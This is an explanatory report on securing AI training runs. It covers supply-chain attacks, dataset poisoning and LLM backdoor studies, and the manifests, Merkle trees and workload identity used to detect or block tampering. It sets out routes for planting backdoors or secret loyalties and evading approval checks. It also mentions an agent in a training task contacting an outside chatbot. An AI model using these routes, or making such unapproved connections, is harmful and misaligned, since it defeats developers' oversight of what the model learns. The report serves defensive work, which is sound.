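Many software projects on GitHub build and test their code automatically using small programs called actions. The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects. NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that on 14 and 15 March 2025 an attacker moved the tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a malicious commit.

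Anyone who reviewed a project's build instructions saw the same version number as before, but the build ran new code that copied passwords and access keys from the machine's memory into the build log. Public projects often have public logs, where anyone could read these credentials. *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), OSV's copy of GitHub's advisory, reports over 23,000 affected repositories. That figure seems to include every repository that used the action, even those that didn't run a build on those two days.

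Specifying an exact version number gave no protection, because version numbers on GitHub are tags, which their owner can move to a different commit. Projects that specified a commit kept running the old code, unless someone had chosen the malicious commit during the attack.

According to OSV, the security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its software flagged an unexpected connection to an outside server. Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025) reports that the maintainers later pointed the tags away from the malicious commit. This protected users, but it also means that someone who inspects the tags today will find nothing wrong. To find out later what a training job ran, a developer needs a log of commits and digests from the time of the run.

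CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) adds that the attacker may have got in through another compromised action. The pipeline that builds a training image can use many such tools, and none appears in the example job's manifest. If a compromised tool altered the image during the build, the approvers would sign the digest of the altered image, and every machine would run that image.

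### Two packages with the same name

PyTorch's developers publish a test version, the nightly build, every day. In December 2022, it depended on a package called torchtriton, which they distributed from their own server. Somebody else uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public index that Python's installer, pip, uses by default. PyTorch explained on 31 December that pip gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI package instead of the developers' own. The stable releases were unaffected.

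A reviewer reading the dependency list would have seen the correct name of a real PyTorch component. The name was a mutable reference, because the package pip installed under it depended on which servers pip checked and what they hosted that day.

The stranger's package contained a program that collected environment variables and files from the user's home directory, including keys for logging in to other machines, and sent them out in DNS queries. A firewall that ignored DNS would have let the queries through, as in OpenAI's September 2026 incident. Training jobs often receive passwords for data and checkpoint storage in environment variables, so a thief could have used the stolen passwords to change the inputs of later runs.

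The program ran only when other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

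### Abandoned model names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name, as in `author/model`. When authors deleted their accounts, anyone could register the old account names. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, looked for abandoned names that people still used. They found several in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one from each catalogue and uploaded models containing code that gave them access to the machines running the models on both platforms. They removed the code after the demonstration.

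A customer would have seen a familiar model in a large company's catalogue and, on Vertex AI, a mark showing that Google had verified it for deployment. But the platform ran someone else's model, because it relied on the author's account name, which was a mutable reference.

Users are more likely to notice that an account has been deleted than that its models have moved. After a deletion, downloads fail until someone registers the name again. If an author transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so downloads continue to work. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users notice no interruption.

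Saraf and Balassiano found reusable model names in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors had disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano still consider name reuse a risk for anyone who loads models by name alone. It can also affect people who never use Hugging Face directly, because other catalogues, such as Kaggle's, copy models from it.

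### Code that a training job downloads for itself

Researchers may change a training program many times a day, and building a new image for every change is slow. A common compromise is to put the large, stable libraries in the image and have the job fetch everything else when it starts.

Start-up scripts often install Python packages from a list, which may name only the packages the program uses directly and allow a range of versions, such as 2.0 or later. Each time the script runs, pip chooses versions of the listed packages and all their direct and indirect dependencies. NVIDIA acknowledges a similar gap in its own releases. It publishes an archive of the source code for the packages installed in one of its images, but it determines the package versions for the image and the archive at different times. If a new version of a package comes out in between, the two no longer match. The example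 job would start about 24 times in three weeks, counting restarts, so it would have many more chances to pick up a different version.

Jobs also clone source code from a repository. If the script checks out the branch `main`, each of the 256 machines gets the latest version at the time of its own request, so a colleague who pushes a change while the machines are cloning can leave them with different code. Checking out commit `4be1…d07c` instead gives them all the reviewed code.

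Loading a model can also bring in code. Some models need Python code that is not included in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. If a researcher enables `trust_remote_code`, the library can download this code and run it with all the job's permissions. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files. The `revision` setting pins the version of the model's repository, but the code may come from a different repository. A separate setting, `code_revision`, controls the version of that code and defaults to the latest, so a reviewer who sees that `revision` is set can wrongly conclude that everything is pinned.

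Scripts on shared storage are the least visible, because reading one looks like opening any other file. A job might run an evaluation script from `/shared/tools/` after every 5,000 batches. The resolved configuration fixes only the script's path, as with a shared library folder, so anyone who can write to `/shared/tools/` can change what the job does during the run.

A developer can find many of these fetches by starting the job without a network connection or shared folders and seeing what fails. A trial shorter than 5,000 batches would miss the evaluation script, though.

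### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can require exact version numbers, a lockfile with hashes, an internal mirror, or a read-only file system with no outbound network. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each works best when added to the ones before it. The table assumes the developer recorded the hashes or filled the mirror before the change.

| Incident | Exact version | Hash, digest or commit | Internal mirror | No outbound network |
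|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyverno | No | Yes | Yes, unless someone takes over the mirror | No, the machine fetches the image before the job starts |
| tj-actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the malicious code had to download a further script |
| PyTorch nightly | Not reliably, a stranger can reuse a version number | Yes | Yes, if it never falls back on PyPI | Yes, the installation would fail |
| Model names | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes, the download would fail |

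Exact version numbers add little work for researchers, who only have to change them by hand when they want an update. They keep a new release from accidentally changing a job's behaviour, but they don't stop a publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, from changing what an existing number refers to.

A lockfile lists every package the job needs, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and the SHA-256 digest of each file. Pip has a mode that refuses any file without a matching digest. If the lockfile is in the source repository, the approvers' signature covers the packages too, because the signed manifest fixes the commit and the commit fixes the lockfile. For models, Saraf and Balassiano similarly recommend loading a specific commit. A stranger who takes over an abandoned name wouldn't have that commit, so the download would fail.

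Researchers have to regenerate the lockfile whenever they add or update a package, which is a nuisance for anyone who uses nightly builds. When a machine compiles a package from source, the installer may download build tools that the lockfile doesn't list. A lockfile can also preserve a bad package. Someone who created a lockfile on 27 December 2022 could have recorded the malicious torchtriton package with a correct digest. A rule against using releases less than a week old would help, since the attacks on tj-actions and PyTorch both came to light within days. The team would then also wait a week for urgent fixes, unless it made exceptions.

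An internal mirror is a server with the developer's own copies of packages, images and models. Jobs can download only from this server. The mirror protects jobs from deleted accounts and moved tags, and gives the security team one place to examine new software. Researchers have to wait until someone adds the package they want, which may take days if a person reviews each request. Some mirrors avoid the wait by copying anything from the internet on demand, but then they can also copy a stranger's package.

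The mirror becomes part of the trusted base, because its administrators, or anyone who breaks into it, can replace a package, and a job that asks for packages by name and version will install the replacement. Without hashes, a mirror has the same weakness as a public index, though fewer people can tamper with it. If the job also checks packages against the hashes in a lockfile, whoever controls the mirror can only withhold packages. The mirror should also refuse uploads from the jobs it serves, which OpenAI's package service did not do in July 2026.

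The strictest option is to put all the code in the image, make its file system read-only, and block every connection except those to the example job's three permitted destinations, so that a forgotten runtime fetch stops the job. Researchers have to build a new image for every change, but the machines only need to download the layers that changed. Sending a complete 20-gigabyte image to 256 machines would transfer about 5 terabytes, while sending only a changed top layer of 50 megabytes would transfer about 13 gigabytes. Reviewing each new image will probably take much longer than downloading it.

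Programs also need somewhere to write temporary files, so the developer has to add a few writable folders, which can let code back in. PyTorch, for example, can compile parts of a model at the start of a job and save the result for next time. Keeping these files on shared storage shortens every restart, but the job then runs compiled code that the image digest doesn't cover. Giving each launch its own empty folder solves this, but it means compiling everything again about 24 times.

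Even with these restrictions, somebody with administrator access can alter the image's files on a machine's disk. The machine checks the layers as it downloads them, then unpacks them into ordinary files. According to an older post on the blog of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, OpenShift's container software did not check the unpacked files again, and the writer knew of no other container software that did. Some Linux systems can now verify files each time a program reads them, but an administrator who controls the operating system may be able to turn that off.

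## Datasets that changed after they were indexed

Strangers can take over expired web addresses much as they can take over abandoned model names, and some large datasets consist mostly of web addresses. LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset for training image models, lists about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Publishers distribute lists instead of images because storing the images is expensive and sharing them may breach copyright or privacy rules. Anyone who trains on LAION-400M therefore has to download the images from millions of websites, perhaps years after the list appeared.

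### The price of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M

Domain names are rented, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and return any image from the old addresses, though they can't change the captions in the published list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured what this would cost an attacker. In 2022 they looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted the images on expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

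New datasets have the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains expired in that time.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and logged the requests. They returned only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. In 60 percent of attempts, the trained model gave a particular image the wrong label they had chosen. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

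### Digests for images and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add the SHA-256 digest of each image to the list. The download program then discards any image whose digest doesn't match. This stops the attack completely as long as the list is genuine.

The digest check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, and either change produces a new digest. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, leaving a third of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned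 image to match a perceptual hash, so the team doesn't consider it a real defence.

After the team reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, began to publish SHA-256 digests. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets released later in 2023 had no digests. Two older face-image datasets had included digests for years, but among the most popular download scripts the team examined for each, only one per dataset checked downloads against them.

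A company planning a large training run can avoid most of the harmless mismatches by downloading the data once, keeping the copy, and having the approvers sign its digest. The company has to store the data for training anyway, and later changes on the web won't affect its copy. But the signed digest will still cover whatever the websites returned on the day of the download, including any images from domains that had changed hands.

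### 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to implant a backdoor, which would make large models harder to attack. In this joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

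The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. That was 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

The study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the example job because both train an existing model further. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

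Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is easy to measure but rarely what an attacker would want. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

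Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They tried each prompt 32 times and counted it if at least one attempt produced a malicious command. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, their largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command for 92.7 percent of prompts with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. The rate was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 percent in a single training run.

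A dangerous backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but in this setting a few thousand documents produced only a weak backdoor. In both studies, the models were also trained to give a fixed response to a fixed kind of trigger. A secret loyalty that adapts to circumstances may need far more data, or a different kind of data, and neither study included an attempt to create one.

### Why spot checks miss a small swap

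Suppose approvers want to check a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, it contains 15 billion documents. Assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to compromise the model at this scale, although nobody has shown this. An approver who reads 10,000 documents at random would have about a one in 6,000 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

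Checking the digests of randomly chosen files doesn't help much either. At four bytes per token, the 250 documents take up less than two megabytes, so they fit easily into one file. A developer who checks 600 of a dataset's 60,000 files will miss the altered one 99 percent of the time.

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because attackers must choose their documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Someone who swaps a file after the approval avoids the dataset inspection, which is already over, but not the inspection of the model. Anthropic also thinks that attackers have more trouble getting their text into a dataset than producing enough of it. A colleague who can write to `/shared/corpora/code/` can get text in with little difficulty.

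### Binding a dataset with a Merkle tree

Since random checks are too weak, the training job has to verify all the data it reads. A Merkle tree lets it do this piece by piece against a single digest in the manifest.

To build a tree for four data files, A, B, C and D, a tool computes the digest of each file. It joins the digests of A and B and computes the digest of the result, then does the same for C and D. It joins these two new digests and computes the digest of the result, which is the root. To verify file C, a machine that has the file and the root needs only the digest of D and the combined digest of A and B. These two digests are the proof. The machine computes the digest of C, combines it with D's in the same way, combines the result with the digest for A and B, and compares the final digest with the root. If even one bit of C has changed, the two won't match.

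The 15-trillion-token dataset takes up 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Splitting it into one-gigabyte files (shards) gives a tree with 60,000 leaves. Each level has half as many digests as the one below, so there are 16 steps from a leaf to the root. The proof for a shard has one 32-byte digest per step, or 512 bytes in total. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about 17 hours to hash all the shards. If 256 machines share the work, each needs about four minutes, provided the storage can deliver 256 gigabytes per second.

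The example job uses a simpler arrangement, a digest of a list of file digests. For 60,000 shards that list is only 1.9 megabytes, so every machine can keep a copy and a tree would save very little. Trees become useful when the pieces are smaller. Training programs usually shuffle the data and may read a few kilobytes from one shard and a few from another, but a machine can't verify part of a one-gigabyte shard without reading all of it. With one-megabyte pieces, the list would grow to 1.9 gigabytes, while a tree's proof for one piece would need only 26 digests, or 832 bytes.

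Developers also have to decide when to check. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes that the training program verify the root before loading any data and stop if it doesn't match. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, also allow continuous checks during training when the data is streamed. Continuous checks suit a large run better and spread the 17 hours of computation over the whole three weeks.

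### What a matching root leaves open

A correct root shows that each piece of data the job verified belongs to the approved dataset. It doesn't show how the job used the data, or whether the job used all of it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) likewise describes its Merkle tree as evidence that records are intact, which is different from evidence that the training was correct.

Mixture weights are probably the easiest thing to abuse. They determine how often the training program draws on each source, such as code, news or encyclopedias. If a source makes up 0.1 percent of the text and someone raises its weight fiftyfold, it will supply nearly 5 percent of the training data, yet every document will still match the root. The example job's resolved configuration covers the weights if they are ordinary settings, but some programs read them from a separate file or adjust them during the run.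 The manifest then needs a digest of that file or of the code that makes the adjustments.

A researcher could use a filter that drops every document containing a certain word to remove the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The remaining documents would all have valid proofs, so a checker needs the filter's code and settings, or a log of the pieces the job actually trained on, to detect the omission.

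The order of the data can matter too. Clean training gradually weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, so poisoned text might have more effect near the end of a run than near the beginning. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by repeating parts of it, therefore has the developer commit to the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision as well as the roots of the dataset and the starting model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a checker can use a seed and the step number to work out which examples belong in each batch. The design can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on each language's share.

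The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that a model reads, is often a small file stored beside the checkpoint. If the dataset is stored as text, editing this file changes what the model learns without changing the data. If the dataset is stored as numbers, as in the 60-terabyte example, reviewers need the tokenizer to turn the numbers back into text, and a doctored copy could produce harmless text in place of the real content. The manifest should therefore include the tokenizer's digest.

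Other preprocessing code removes duplicates, cuts documents to length and joins short ones together. If it runs inside the training job, the container image should cover it. More often a separate job does this work weeks earlier, and the root covers only the output. An approver who has reviewed the raw documents then needs a provenance record as evidence that the approved code turned them into the approved shards.

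The root also doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the approvers signed. Carlini and colleagues describe how this could happen with Wikipedia. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of it, and the software that makes the snapshots visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker could insert false text shortly before the software reached an article. Volunteers might remove the text within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot. The estimate ignores obstacles such as blocked accounts.

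Every digest of such a snapshot would match. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back and apply later corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Poison that looks like ordinary prose would be harder to find. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments simply stated a false rule, for example in what looked like routine technical notes.

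In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf of the tree covers a document's text along with its source, its licence and a digest for its preprocessing. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can find which approved datasets contain it. The tree only protects these labels from later changes, so whoever builds it still has to make sure they are accurate.

### Similarity fingerprints

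An exact digest can show that two datasets differ, but not by how much. The security company Trail of Bits designed a prototype tool, Datasig, to estimate this without access to the data. Datasig computes a digest for each item in the dataset, then applies 400 more hash functions to these digests. It keeps only the smallest result from each function, and these 400 results form the dataset's fingerprint. The share of positions at which two fingerprints match estimates the datasets' overlap, which is the number of items in both divided by the number in either.

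Trail of Bits tested Datasig on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Datasig estimated a 52.5 percent overlap between the full training set and half of it, when the true overlap was 50 percent. The company gives an error of about 5 percent for fingerprints of this length.

That is accurate enough to tell whether two models probably had the same training data, or how much a dataset has grown between versions, but it will almost certainly miss a small swap. If someone replaces 250 of 15 billion documents, the chance that any of the fingerprint's 400 results changes is about one in 75,000. An approver who accepted a similarity of 95 percent would be allowing changes to hundreds of millions of documents.

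The tool also counts an item as different after a harmless change, because it starts from the items' exact digests. For Conceptual Captions 3M, it would estimate an overlap of only about 22 percent between the original images and those that Carlini and colleagues downloaded in 2023. A manifest should therefore contain an exact digest. In an amended manifest, an accompanying fingerprint could give the approvers a rough idea of how much of the data is new.

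Some proposals check even less. *Dataset Identifiers in Machine Learning Model Signature for Lineage Tracing* (Max, 2025) describes a system that stores an identifier for each training dataset in the model's checkpoints. When the program saves a checkpoint, it compares the dataset's size with the recorded size and fails if they differ. This would catch a researcher who accidentally added a folder, but not someone who replaced documents with others of the same length.

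### Data that a job produces while it trains

In reinforcement learning, most of the text that the model learns from does not exist when the approvers review the job, so there is no finished dataset to sign. The model generates that text during training. After a grader scores a round of the model's attempts, the training program adjusts the weights, and the adjusted model produces the next round.

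They can instead approve everything that generates the text. Suppose the developer adds a second stage to the example job, in which the model repairs faulty programs and automatic tests score the repairs. The manifest for this stage would need several new fields.

| Field | What it should fix |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Merkle root of the prompts, the faulty programs and the tests |
| Environment | Digest of the container image in which the model's repairs run |
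| Grader | Digest of the scoring code and, if a model does the scoring, of its weights, instructions and settings |
| Sampling | Digest of the code that generates attempts, with the number of attempts per task, the length limit and the setting for randomness |
| Task selection | Seed and rules for choosing the next tasks |

A developer who protects only the grader would still be exposed to attacks through the prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes such an attack on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The attacker poisons only the prompts, setting up the tasks so that the model earns rewards for harmful output and loses them for refusing. Because the grader is unchanged, its digest would still match.

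Graders need protection too, especially when they run as a separate service. If the training program sends its attempts to a service called `grader-latest`, the team that runs the service can replace the scoring model during the run. Even if the change is sensible, it affects what the model being trained learns, just as new training data would. To catch this, the service could send the digest of its scoring model with each score, and the training program could stop if the digest differs from the one in the manifest.

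Tasks that let the model search the live web have the same problem as LAION's list of addresses, because the pages can change during the run. Saving a copy of the relevant pages, with a digest, solves this, but the model then practises on an outdated and much smaller web, which some teams may not accept. Unplanned connections matter as well. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, an agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot, and any answers it received could have influenced the attempts that training later rewarded.

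The manifest describes how the job should produce its data, so the run also has to record what it produced. For each attempt, the run should record the task, the version of the weights that generated it, the full text, including any tool results, the score and the grader's digest. The version matters because many systems keep generating attempts with slightly old weights while the training program computes new ones. After each update, the training program can build a Merkle tree over the attempts it used and send the root to a log that nobody can edit. The roots can also go into the signed records that link the run's checkpoints.

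Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If the second stage uses 4,096 attempts per update and 10,000 tokens per attempt, each update produces 164 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. Over 5,000 updates, that is about 820 gigabytes, less than a single checkpoint of the example job.

With this log, an auditor can run the approved tests on the recorded repairs and compare the scores. The comparison is simple when the tests give the same result every time. But a scoring model may give slightly different scores on different hardware, so the auditor would have to allow some variation, and an attacker might be able to hide small changes within it.

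The log can also contain attempts the model never made. A researcher who controls the sampling code could insert text written by another model, give it a high score and record it as the model's own work. The tests might not expose this, because the inserted repair could be correct, and deserve its score, and still teach the model something else. To find such text, an auditor would have to load the recorded weights and check whether they could plausibly have produced it, which is one use for recomputing parts of a run.

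## Google's check of code and settings before a job gets credentials

The digests in a manifest protect a training run only if some system compares them with the job about to start, and if people gain little by avoiding that comparison. Google built such a system, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), for its ordinary software. Borg assigns the company's programs to machines and starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). BAB is meant to keep a single employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, from reading users' data with a program that nobody else has reviewed.

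### From code review to certificate

A Google Cloud paper, current as of May 2024, describes four steps that come before the check. An engineer writes a source code change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. Google often lacks the same controls for changes that outside developers make to open-source code. That gap would be larger for a training job built on PyTorch than for a service that Google wrote.

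A build system then turns the reviewed code into a program, in an environment that the engineers requesting the build cannot access. It signs a provenance record that lists the sources, dependencies, build parameters and digests of the resulting files. The program goes into a container image, and a job description specifies the image, arguments and flags for Borg to use. Finally, the job gets a service identity, an account that belongs to a service instead of a person. Only the staff who run that service can start or change jobs under its identity.

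When someone submits the job, Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults BAB, which checks the job against the policy for its identity. By default, Google must be able to trace the image to human-readable source code, that code must come from a specified place in the company's repository, and any settings supplied at deployment must have gone through the same review as code. If the job passes, Borg Prime starts it and issues a certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. If the job fails, Borg Prime does neither, even if the person who submitted it is authorized to launch jobs. Loosening the policy also requires a reviewed change. Google later put BAB's main ideas into SLSA, an open specification for securing software supply chains.

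A BAB policy is a standing rule, whereas a manifest approves one job. A policy that accepts any reviewed code from a certain folder could therefore accept last year's version of a program. Spradlin and colleagues suggest that a policy can also require a recent enough version, but approvers of a large run would want the policy to contain the exact digests they signed.

The scheduler also has to identify which manifest applies to a job. Google's engineers at first stored provenance records in a database and looked them up by digest. Many different builds had produced an empty file, so that file's digest alone had millions of records, and BAB had to search them for one that satisfied the policy. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the record with the artifact instead. A training scheduler that accepted any signed manifest with a matching settings digest would have a worse problem, because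 two runs can share settings but use different data. The researcher should have to submit one manifest with the job, and every field should match.

### Why credentials matter more than rejection

Rejecting a job works only if every job goes through the controller, so Spradlin and colleagues recommend that machines accept work only from the controller. An administrator might still log in to a machine and start a program by hand, but the program would have no certificate, and a data store that requires one would deny it access. To get the data, the administrator would also have to bypass the data store's check or steal an approved job's certificate.

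This protection disappears if people can get to the data another way. Researchers who can read the dataset with their own accounts can copy it and give the copy to any program. The weak version of the example job has this problem because it reads its data from a shared folder that many people can open.

Google designed BAB mainly to protect data from programs, but approvers of a training run also need to keep unapproved data from affecting the model. A researcher who wants to train a secret loyalty into the coding assistant may not need the approved dataset, but they do need the starting weights and a place to save the result where later stages will accept it. The developer should therefore require the job's identity for reading the starting checkpoint, writing to `/runs/example-job/` and obtaining signed checkpoint records. An unapproved program could not then easily pass off its output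 as the example job's. It could still occupy accelerators, which is a reason to keep the scheduler's own check.

### How SPIRE identifies a machine and a job

Developers outside Google can use SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE examines the job rather than relying on a password in an environment variable, then issues a certificate that expires within an hour by default. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) lists Google's internal authentication service as one of the project's inspirations.

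A central SPIRE server keeps a list of identities and the conditions for getting each one. Every machine runs a program called the agent. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, the agent first proves which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a private key in a security chip. The server checks this proof and sends the agent the list entries that apply to that machine.

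When a job starts, it connects to the agent through a local channel and requests an identity. It needs no password. The agent gets the job's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up other properties, such as the Unix user or, on Kubernetes, the account and namespace (a named section of the cluster). If these match an entry, the agent gives the job a certificate and a private key. The data store, not SPIRE, decides what the job may read, based on the identity in the certificate.

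The value of the certificate therefore depends on the conditions in the entry. Vega gives the example of a payments service that must run on a certain group of machines, in the namespace `payments`, under the account `pay-svc`, and from an image with the ID `442ca9`. An introductory SPIFFE tutorial uses only a namespace and a service account. Anyone who can create jobs in that namespace can usually choose the account too, so they could get the identity for any image. The certificate would then show that someone with the right permissions launched the job, but not which code it ran.

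Adding the image to the conditions requires care in choosing its identifier. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, documentation for a commercial identity product, warns that the image's name reflects a tag and recommends the digest of the image's configuration for policies that need a fixed image. A reviewer of Souto's *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*, a proposed change to SPIRE's documentation, said that SPIRE's own image ID should be a shortened version of the same digest. If the whole ID were only the six characters in Vega's example, an attacker could find another image with the same ID in about 17 million attempts, which is easy for a computer.

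The configuration digest also differs from the one in the example job's manifest, `7c1e…a940`, which is the digest of the image's list of layers. That list includes the configuration digest, so the scheduler can download the list, check it against `7c1e…a940` and read the value the agent needs.

Some products issue an identity only if the image has a valid signature. With Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation*, software on the machine finds the digest of the running image, fetches the signatures for that digest, and sends them to the server that issues identities. This blocks unsigned images but, as with signed models, doesn't block old or experimental ones that the build team signed.

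### The example job with a protected dataset

Suppose the developer encrypts the example job's dataset and keeps the key in a separate service. That service releases the key only to the identity `spiffe://lab.example/runs/example-job`. A job must meet these conditions to get the identity and use it:

| Condition | Required value | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | one of 256 machines reserved for approved runs | SPIRE server |
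| Namespace and account | `example-job`, `trainer` | SPIRE agent |
| Image | configuration digest `a6f3…29bd`, taken from the list `7c1e…a940` | SPIRE agent |
| Start command, flags and environment variables | identical to those in the manifest | scheduler |
| Resolved configuration | `e03b…5f12` | start-up program in the approved image |

The start command is a new field in the manifest. An image usually contains many programs, including a command shell, and a job description can start any of them without changing the image's digest. If a researcher could start a shell in the approved image, the agent would give that shell the same identity as the training program.

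At launch, the scheduler verifies the approvers' signatures, compares the job description with the manifest, and adds the entry for this identity to the SPIRE server. The machines then start the image, and its start-up program combines the settings, computes their digest, and stops unless the result is `e03b…5f12`. It then requests the identity and uses it to get the dataset key. The key lets the job read the dataset but doesn't guarantee that the dataset is unchanged, so the training program still has to check each piece of data against the signed list.

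The list of entries needs its own protection. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains that several entries can grant the same identity. Someone with permission to add entries could leave the example job's entry unchanged and add a second one that grants the same identity without requiring a particular image. The developer should let only the scheduler add entries, and should log each addition where administrators cannot delete the record.

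The developer cannot take back a key after releasing it. If the data store instead checks the job's certificate at every read, the approvers can withdraw approval during the run. The scheduler then deletes the entry, the agent stops renewing the certificate, and the job loses access to the remaining data within about an hour.

Vega lists continuously verifying every workload's integrity as one of the project's goals. The conditions above don't achieve this, because a job keeps getting new certificates even if someone edits its libraries inside the running container, as former colleagues allege happened in the ByteDance case. Someone who logs in to the container and starts a second program could also get a certificate, since that program has the same account, namespace and image. The developer would have to forbid such logins during approved runs, which would make debugging harder.

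The agent also gets its information about the job from software on the same machine. An administrator who controls the operating system can make the agent report the approved image while a different program runs. Some designs reduce this dependence by basing the identity on measurements made by the hardware.

### How settings combine

BAB's default policy requires review of a production job's flags and parameters, but a training program combines these with settings from other places. Typically, a settings file overrides the default in the code, an environment variable overrides the file, and a flag overrides all three. This order varies between programs, so a reviewer can't assume it. Some programs also fetch values from a server after they start.

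The table shows how this could work when the weak version of the example job launches. The values are invented, and a dash means the source doesn't set a value.

| Setting | Default | `code-70b.yaml` | Environment variable | Flag | Settings server | Value in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | – | – | – | 0.00002 |
| Batches between checkpoints | 1,000 | 5,000 | – | – | – | 5,000 |
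| Extra data folder | none | – | `/shared/tmp/extra/` | – | – | `/shared/tmp/extra/` |
| Filter for malicious code | on | on | – | off | – | off |
| Share of hacking tools in the data | 0% | 1% | – | – | 20% | 20% |

An approver who read only the file would be right about the first two settings and wrong about the other three.

The approvers could sign the code, the file, the flags, the environment variables and the server's values separately. If they left nothing out, this would fix the outcome, because the code determines how the sources combine. But they would have to work out the resolved configuration (the last column) themselves, for perhaps several hundred settings. It also includes values that the program calculates from others, such as the amount of data per machine, which appear in none of the sources.

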